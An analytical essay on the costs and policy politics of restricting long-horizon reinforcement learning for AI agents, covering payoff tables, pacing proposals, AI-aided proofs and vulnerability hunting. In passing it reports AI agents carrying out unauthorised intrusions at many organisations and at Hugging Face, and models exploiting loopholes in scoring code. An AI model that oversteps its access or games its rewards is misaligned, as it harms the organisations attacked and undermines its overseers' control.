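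A restricted developer might also save money by having fewer incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Its two pauses in RL totalled at most about 25 days. If the restriction had prevented both pauses, and each day of pause delayed the company by a day, it would have saved OpenAI less than a month, about a fifth of the four-month lag in the estimate most favourable to the restriction. OpenAI might also have spent less on monitoring, though it would still have needed some.

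The risk of a catastrophe could change this calculation. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A developer that thought the restriction would noticeably reduce this risk might choose it even at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. But if it acted alone, it would pay the whole cost and still face much of the danger to its business, because it would remain exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

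### Why the restriction differs from a pause

A developer that pauses for six weeks falls at most six weeks behind and can then train its next model by the best method it knows. But the restriction would apply to every later model, so the developer could fall further behind every year. A lag that began at eight months and grew by 2.4 months a year, as in the earlier example, would reach 15.2 months after three years.

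Customers would also notice the restriction more than they would notice a delayed release. They don't know when a company planned to release its next model, so a few weeks' delay looks like an ordinary gap between releases. But if the company's agent fails at jobs a rival's agent can finish, anyone who tries both will notice.

Anthropic and OpenAI lost less ground from their pauses in 2026 because both slowed down in the same few months. When Anthropic delayed, OpenAI had recently lost several weeks itself. A developer that adopted the restriction alone could not expect its rivals to slow down too every year.

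OpenAI's decision to train without internet access is the change most like giving up long-horizon RL, since it has no fixed end date and changes what models can learn from. OpenAI could accept this limit because a saved copy of the web provides much of the same practice. Developers have partial substitutes for long-horizon RL on ordinary software repairs, but nothing comparable for tasks that take days or weeks, so they would probably lose much more by giving it up.

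The restriction would also be difficult to keep. A restricted developer would feel more pressure each year as its rivals pulled ahead, whereas a pause ends before the pressure builds much. The developer could drop the restriction at any time by adding long-horizon RL to a model it had already trained. Together AI did this with a small model in only six days, and a frontier developer might need only a few months.

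## Would the cost fall if rivals or governments joined?

A developer would lose much less from the restriction if its rivals accepted it too, because customers would have no stronger agent to switch to. The public would lose more, because nobody would sell the stronger agent. In 2026, AI companies and the US government proposed several plans for coordinated restraint, but none of the main ones would limit the length of training episodes or the kind of reward.

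### Two developers and one restriction

Suppose developers A and B share a market. As in the earlier example, an unrestricted agent repairs 65 of every 100 bugs and a restricted one repairs 50. The table gives invented figures for each developer's yearly sales, and the number of bugs that the best agent available to customers can repair.

| | B unrestricted | B restricted |
|---|---|---|
| A unrestricted | A $50 billion, B $50 billion; 65 bugs | A $65 billion, B $30 billion; 65 bugs |
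| A restricted | A $30 billion, B $65 billion; 65 bugs | A $45 billion, B $45 billion; 50 bugs |

If A accepts the restriction alone, it loses $20 billion a year, but customers can still get 65 bugs fixed by going to B. If both accept it, each loses only $5 billion, because a few customers decide that the weaker agents aren't worth buying. Sharing the restriction cuts A's loss by three-quarters, but society is now worse off too, because 15 more bugs go unfixed.

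On sales alone, neither developer has a reason to agree to a shared restriction. But suppose an unrestricted agent from either company could cause an accident that hurts both, through damage, lawsuits or a public backlash. Let the expected loss to each be $x$ billion dollars a year if at least one of them is unrestricted. Both then prefer a shared restriction to none when $45 > 50 - x$, or $x > 5$. However, a developer that breaks the agreement earns $65 - x$, which is more than the 45 it earns by keeping it when $x < 20$. If $x$ is between 5 and 20, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both want the agreement, but each does better by breaking it, so somebody has to enforce it.

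When $x$ is above 20, each developer will keep the agreement if it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. But if one developer goes ahead, the other earns $50 - x$ by doing the same and only $30 - x$ by holding back.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that the race to build superintelligence may be more like a stag hunt than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by ten points if the rival is also rushing, but raises it by 40 points if the rival is holding back. Carlsmith concedes that this holds only if both sides believe in the danger, because a player who thinks the danger is close to zero will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Developers could easily disagree about how much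 danger long-horizon RL adds, since nobody has measured it.

### Who would have to join?

An American agreement would need to include at least OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit. Scientific American quotes a sceptic who says Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, would never slow down, but a law could force him to. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He thinks it helps that a government can certify AI systems without building any, much as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft.

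Anyone with enough chips can add long-horizon RL to an open-weight model, so an agreement among the largest companies would leave a gap unless it also covered the makers of such models or the owners of large computing clusters.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, which partly measures the same gap because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The gap in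 useful ability may be larger than the gap in benchmark scores.

These gaps give a rough idea of how long American developers could keep their lead if they alone accepted the restriction. Even if they stopped training altogether, a rival six months behind would need six months to catch up. Under the restriction, American developers would keep improving their models, but each new model would be weaker than it could have been. The table uses the earlier estimates of that loss. The mild case is a four-month setback that never grows, the middle case is an eight-month setback that grows by 2.4 months a year, and the severe case is a setback of about thirteen months that grows by about five months a year.

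| American lead at the start | Mild loss | Middle loss | Severe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | level after 4 months | lost after 4 months | lost after 4 months |
| 6 months | shrinks to 2 months | lost after 6 months | lost after 6 months |
| 12 months | shrinks to 8 months | lost after 20 months | lost after 12 months |

If American developers lead Chinese developers by six to twelve months, they would lose that lead after six to twenty months, unless they lose little by giving up this training. This estimate assumes that Chinese developers improve as fast as an unrestricted American company. They might not, because they have fewer chips and would have weaker American models to imitate.

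An agreement that included China would last longer, though not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues expect that if American and Chinese developers paused together, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Carlsmith reaches a similar figure from an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader after $8 \log_2 10 \approx 27$ months. A developer with a hundredth would need about four and a half years.

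### What the 2026 proposals would limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said pacing does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

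In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

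The wait may slow AI progress less than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. Researchers lose little because they can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

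To pace AI development, Amodei would let an agency block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he does not specify those levels. Such a rule could indirectly encourage the restriction, because a developer might offer process rewards as its safety improvement. But the developer could equally well offer better monitoring without changing its rewards.

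OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on levels of *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, that they won't pass until they can monitor AI better. OpenAI tracks its logarithm,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that major abilities in mathematics and computer security appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.91 to 0.7 means that the typical probability of the right token rises from 40% to 50%.

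This limit would have almost the opposite effect to the restriction. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the measure as essentially pretraining loss, so it leaves out whatever RL adds later. A developer at the limit could still make its RL episodes as long as it liked, and would have more reason to do so because it could no longer improve its pretrained model. Pachocki mentions "other measurements", which could close this gap, but he hasn't specified them.

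The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September has even less to do with training methods. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders also proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

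Anthropic's review of its RL environments, which Mynavi News lists among the company's measures to improve alignment, is the closest anyone has come to addressing training objectives. Such a review could remove tasks that reward cheating while keeping outcome rewards for everything else.

### Competition law and inspections

Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing among themselves to offer customers less. A regulator might object to a private agreement on the restriction because, in the payoff table, the developers keep 90% of their sales while their customers lose the better product. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Legislators could avoid the problem by passing a law that imposed the restriction.

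The restriction would also be unusually hard to check. Inspectors can enforce a limit on computing power by counting chips. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, require approval for those above $10^{22}$, and keep any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Together AI's six-day run on 64 processors could have used at most about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations if those were H100s, a thirtieth of the proposed ban threshold. Inspectors would have to read the code that assigns the rewards to learn that the run was long-horizon RL.

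Even then, they could miss outcomes that influence training indirectly, through step scores or the choice of recordings to imitate. An agreement would need precise rules about both. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar weakness. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

Amodei's embedded evaluators might be able to do these checks, since he wants them to assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Giving foreign inspectors the same access would be a threat because, as Carlsmith points out, a Chinese inspector who learned enough to judge an American training method could also help a Chinese laboratory copy it. He also finds the surveillance needed to catch every secret project frightening in itself.

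In June, Anthropic warned more generally that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever quietly continues could take the lead (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

### The national-security objection

The objection is strongest if long-horizon agents are dangerous. If American developers give them up and Chinese developers don't, the danger remains, and the United States has weaker agents to defend itself with. The skills at stake have direct military uses. Goldstein cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. China could sign an agreement and continue in secret, and the United States might not find out until it had fallen behind. If AI speeds up AI research, the country that gets ahead may stay ahead. Carlsmith,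 who favours restraint, takes seriously the possibility that an authoritarian state could gain permanent military and economic dominance this way.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument even though it wants to slow down. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else.

President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). He also thinks fears about AI are overblown. In the payoff example, he believes $x$ is small, so a promise of Chinese restraint wouldn't by itself change his mind.

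### Replies to the objection

A lead over China doesn't protect the United States from accidents caused by its own developers. An American company's agents broke into Hugging Face. China has the same interest in avoiding such accidents, and in September Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Their governments are also setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. These are modest steps, since reporting an accident is much easier than giving up a training method. But Goldstein thinks China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American advantage.

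The United States could also lengthen its lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres. In the middle case above, extending the lead from six months to twelve would let the restriction last twenty months instead of six. But tighter controls might make China less willing to sign an agreement.

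Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, also starts from a short American lead but reaches the opposite conclusion to Trump's in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He would therefore pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

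Carlsmith's case for restraint also includes a standard for judging whether a delay would do society more good than harm. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet this standard.

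By the same reasoning, a shared restriction that delayed superintelligence by ten months would need to bring a reduction of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 points. That is a small reduction, but the restriction would achieve it only if developers didn't make up for the lost ability with larger, equally dangerous models. Carlsmith counts less agentic systems and systems with short-range goals among the ways to steer AI without stopping it, but he expects them to sacrifice more of AI's benefits than their advocates hope.

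## Which scientific results would be lost or delayed?

If every developer had accepted the restriction, most of the scientific results that AI produced in 2026 would probably have come later, but few would have been lost entirely. The strongest cases are in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. The length of the delay would have depended on whether a model that thinks for hours before giving a single answer counts as running a long episode, which the definition of the restriction leaves open.

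### How two famous proofs came about

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents found a smooth flow that breaks down in this way.

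OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that ran code, read a saved copy of the internet and found the proof in about 88 hours. Staff helped direct the work. They moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, and they used a coding agent to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

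GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but it won't consider a prize until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis and colleagues arguing that the Lean proof does not match the 166-page written proof. If they are right, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written argument.

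On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for months. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he can't yet fully explain. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, but their certificate doesn't cover the broader version of the hypothesis that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

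Neither company has said how it rewarded these models in training. The best clue dates from July 2025, when an earlier OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI researchers quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) credited the result to general-purpose RL and longer thinking. One said the same RL system had produced the company's general agent. Outcome rewards therefore very probably contributed to the 2026 proofs. It is less clear that training on long sequences of actions contributed, because the Olympiad model wrote out its answers without using tools.

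### Hundreds of proofs from single prompts

OpenAI's next release suggests that much of this work doesn't need long sequences of actions. In October, the company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

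A developer could keep training models for this kind of work if the restriction limits how many actions an agent takes in the outside world, but not if it limits the length of the reasoning. Three hours of thinking is far longer than the short scored problems that the restriction clearly allows. The safety case gives some support to limiting only actions, since a model that only thinks can't break into another company's systems during training. Brandes would still object, because he distrusts outcome rewards even for mathematics.

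Mathematicians are still checking the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. That would help show which kinds of mathematics are still out of reach.

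One of the manuscripts proves part of the Riemann hypothesis. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists it among the few exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure, so it may have needed more than one prompt.

A correct proof can also be less of a discovery than it seems. In August, OpenAI published ten results that cost only about $2,000 in tokens to find, according to a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In 2025, a system called Aristotle took six hours to prove a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for more than 30 years. But Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and the version without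 it follows from a known result, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben*. Lean can't detect either weakness. The restriction would probably have delayed results like these very little, because a weaker system could have found them.

### Putting the search outside the model

A developer can also get persistence from a program that calls the model repeatedly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works this way. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score its results. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly has a model revise the program and scores the new versions.

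1. Pick a promising program from those found so far, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. Ask a language model to change the program.
3. Run the new version and score its result.
4. Save the program with its score, then return to step 1.

One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. A simple program might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows and fit a tiny one into a gap, for a total of 2.541. AlphaEvolve reached 2.635, just above the previous record of 2.634. The model only had to suggest one plausible edit at a time, and its weights never changed.

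AlphaEvolve's approach suits problems where a computer can score an answer quickly and a slightly better answer gets a slightly better score. Google reported that AlphaEvolve, tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. The approach is much less suited to the Riemann hypothesis, because nearly every attempted proof fails and the score doesn't show which ones came close.

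AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models, and Google hasn't published enough about their training to rule out outcome rewards. Its predecessor, FunSearch, is better evidence that the method can work without such rewards. In 2023, before developers released reasoning models trained on outcomes, FunSearch improved on the best known answer to a combinatorics problem using a model that Google had fine-tuned on code. A developer that gave up long-horizon, outcome-rewarded training would probably make slower progress, though, since AlphaEvolve did worse when Google gave it only a smaller model.

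A search without RL can still exploit loopholes in the scoring code, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner found when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. But each exploit is in a program that people can read and discard, whereas RL would have made the model more likely to exploit loopholes again.

### Systems built for one job

The restriction would hardly affect AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it mainly on shapes that biologists had already measured, and it doesn't act as an agent or receive rewards for completed tasks.

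Narrow systems had also made progress towards the Navier–Stokes problem. In 2025, mathematicians and Google DeepMind used neural networks to find breakdowns in simplified fluid equations. Emil Wiedemann, a mathematician outside the project, said in Spektrum's *KI macht Fortschritte bei einem der weltweit härtesten Mathe-Rätsel* that the approach was among the most promising but still a very long way from a solution. A solution by OpenAI's agents was announced a year later. This general system got much further, but it used millions of dollars' worth of computing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training.

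Taken literally, the restriction would forbid some narrow systems, such as AlphaProof. DeepMind trained AlphaProof by rewarding it for completing proofs of many steps in Lean. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Because AlphaProof can only write lines of proof, exempting systems like it would preserve useful mathematics at little risk.

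### Which fields would lose most?

The loss in each field depends on how people can check a result. The last column gives a rough judgment, because nobody has measured these losses.

| Kind of work | Available check | Likely loss under the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, scheduling, faster algorithms | A program scores each answer in seconds or hours | Small, because search outside the model works well |
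| Proofs of precisely stated theorems | Lean checks the finished proof | Small if long thinking is allowed, otherwise substantial |
| Predicting properties such as protein shapes | Comparison with past measurements | Almost none |
| Long computer studies, such as building and testing a new simulation | Comparison with known data, after days of work | Largest |
| New drugs and materials | Laboratory work, and for drugs, years of trials | Small at first, perhaps larger later |
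| New theories and choosing what to study | Expert judgment, often over years | Small, because developers have no clear outcome to reward |

The restriction would probably most affect long jobs that have a reliable test at the end but are too expensive to repeat thousands of times. For example, an agent building a simulation has to notice its own mistakes over several days, which is the kind of skill that long-horizon RL seems to improve. Outcome rewards work best when results are easy to check, but in those cases developers can also run a weaker model thousands of times and keep the best answer. Where no reliable check exists, developers can't make much use of outcome rewards anyway.

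This assumes that models' skills don't transfer much between fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't generalise far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. If it does generalise, fields where results are hard to check could lose more than the table suggests, because their researchers also benefit from agents trained on mathematics and software.

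### Lost or only late?

A discovery is lost only if neither people nor restricted agents ever make it. That seems unlikely for Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) describes the decade of work that led two mathematicians to prove in 2022 that related fluid equations can break down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer of EPFL said everyone had agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next of Clay's problems to be solved.

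The Riemann hypothesis might have taken people far longer without AI. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, never expected to see even OpenAI's partial result in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. But mathematicians would still have weaker AI under the restriction, so the delay might be months or a few years instead of decades.

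In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, but this account is disputed. According to the *New York Times*, a Copenhagen group says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, researchers were already close to the discovery, and science might have lost little with a weaker agent.

The lag estimate gives a rough idea of how late other discoveries would be if every developer accepted the restriction. In the middle case, restricted agents start eight months behind and fall behind by another 0.2 months every month. After $t$ months, they can do what unrestricted agents could have done at month $t-(8+0.2t)$. If unrestricted agents would have made a discovery at month $u$, restricted agents make it when these two dates match, so the delay is

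$$t-u = 10 + 0.25u.$$

A discovery due one year after the restriction began would be 13 months late, and one due after five years would be 25 months late. In the mild case, every discovery would be four months late.

A temporary delay can cause a permanent loss. If a discovery leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a month, a 13-month delay results in 13,000 more deaths. Delaying the Navier–Stokes proof would do much less harm, because the prize problem concerns theoretical properties that Cook, in *Navier-Stokes in the news*, calls "of little interest in practice". The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications either, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, though a proof confirms many mathematical results that had assumed it.

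### When people and laboratories are the bottleneck

Delaying a discovery doesn't always delay its benefits by the same amount. Mathematicians told NPR in September that they had learned very little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof because it was so hard to read. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, expects the journey from the Riemann announcement to real understanding to be "long and difficult". Hundreds of other AI proofs are waiting for readers, so mathematicians might understand some of them just as soon even if AI had produced them more slowly.

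In medicine, the slow part comes after the computer work. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trial to US approval, and that only 7.9% of those entering trials succeeded. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, says it needed about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to selecting a candidate drug for lung disease. Publishing results from a 71-patient trial took roughly another four years.

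Suppose a laboratory would find a candidate drug in 12 months with an unrestricted agent and 18 months with a restricted one. If trials and review then take 10.5 years, the restricted agent means the drug reaches patients after 144 months instead of 138, about 4% later. If the laboratory already has more candidates than it can test, the slower agent may cause no delay.

Stronger agents could help more by choosing better drug candidates. If they doubled the success rate to 15.8%, companies would need to test half as many drugs for each approval. But a developer who trained an agent directly on approvals would wait years for each reward. Long-horizon RL would therefore have to help indirectly, for example by making agents better at analysing biological data, and no published trial has measured how much that improves the choice of drugs.

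## What would defenders of computer systems lose?

Defenders would find fewer flaws in their software without long-horizon RL. But they might not lose much protection at first, because AI already finds flaws in open-source software faster than people can repair them. The later loss would depend on how many developers gave up the method. If all of them did, attackers would have weaker agents too, but if only one did, attackers could use its rivals' models.

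### Why the work takes so long

Suppose the calendar program has a security flaw, or vulnerability, that lets one user read another's appointments. All four hundred tests pass, so the agent has no failing test to start from and doesn't know the flaw exists. It has to read enough code to learn where the program checks who is asking. It may then suspect the check is missing for shared calendars, set up a private copy of the program with two invented users, and find that one can see the other's appointments. The repair has to block this access but still let people share calendars on purpose. Finally, the agent runs all the tests, writes a new one for the flaw, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

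OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) similarly describes real vulnerability research as sustained reasoning across large, unfamiliar codebases, in which researchers form and test hypotheses. One benchmark OpenAI uses to test security agents allows 300 turns per task by default. Most of the ordinary repairs described earlier needed at most a fifth as many.

The agent also has to notice when a method isn't working. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 examined Ghostscript, a program that processes documents for printing. Feeding it random data and analysing the code turned up nothing, so Claude read the project's change history, found a flaw and then checked for a similar one elsewhere. Changing methods after a failure resembles recovering from errors, which Zhu and colleagues found is mainly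 what RL teaches. Hunting for flaws may therefore depend on long-horizon RL more than most coding does.

Some security tasks are much shorter. Anthropic has Claude compare the design of a new project with a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and lets teams approve their own projects if Claude rates the risk low enough. A restricted model could probably do most of this.

### Language models inside conventional tools

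Some of the best-checked evidence on automated defence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams competed in the final, which ended in August 2025, and their systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, so they could check the results against a known total. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). The teams submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares found and repaired were 37% and 25%.

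The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, according to CyberScoop.

Language models did only part of this work. Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, said the teams had combined them with older methods that analyze code before or while it runs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on 1.9 million queries to language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about four cents a query, so most queries were probably short. A restricted developer could supply models for this kind of combined system. But the competition doesn't show how well those models would do, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had donated credits for their own models, which they had very probably trained with outcome rewards.

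Google's Big Sleep, an agent with tools for reading code and running programs, gives slightly better evidence. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that SQLite's developers had fixed it before it reached a release. The agent started from recent changes to the code, which Google had given it. Google had not yet released a reasoning model, so a model with a good scaffold can apparently find some real flaws without much of the outcome-based training that came later. By August 2025, Google had reported 20 flaws found by Big Sleep. A human expert checked each report before it went out.

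### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its closed programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, on 7 April (Anthropic, 2026). A month later, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of that total comes from the partners' own counts, which outsiders can't check until the partners publish the details.

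Mozilla's results are more informative because Mozilla maintains the Firefox browser and fixed the flaws itself. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. A few months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. This suggests a developer only a few months behind might find far fewer flaws. But Mythos may also have had better pretraining, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the two searches used similar amounts of time and computing power.

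Anthropic also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, so more than a third were either false alarms or less serious than Mythos had rated them.

Mythos found only one flaw in the file-transfer program curl, of low severity, and curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, sees no evidence that it does much better than earlier tools, according to Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* cites an academic paper in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the same flaws. Critics suspect that Mythos owes its success to large amounts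 of computing and long agent runs, not to better reasoning. Even if they are right, giving up long-horizon, outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning could still matter a great deal, because this training improves long agent runs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own work

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer safeguards against security requests, and Daybreak Red offers models with extra security training. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had found two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Google has fixed one of them. OpenAI also claims to have found more than 400 flaws in the core of an unnamed operating system, but it is still working with others to fix them, so outsiders can't yet judge the claim.

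OpenAI also tested its models on advanced security requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Sol with Blue access. These rates mostly measure how readily the models comply. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). For defenders without special access, these refusals may currently matter more than anything the restriction would take away.

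Anthropic's claim to have fixed over 18,000 internal security issues is even harder to assess. Amodei made it in November without a breakdown by severity, and no outside reviewer is known to have confirmed it. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes him calling the number "representative" of what AI is finding across the industry. Some of the issues may have come from code that Claude wrote, so a developer that relied less on coding agents might have had fewer flaws to fix.

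### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. The table gives the totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

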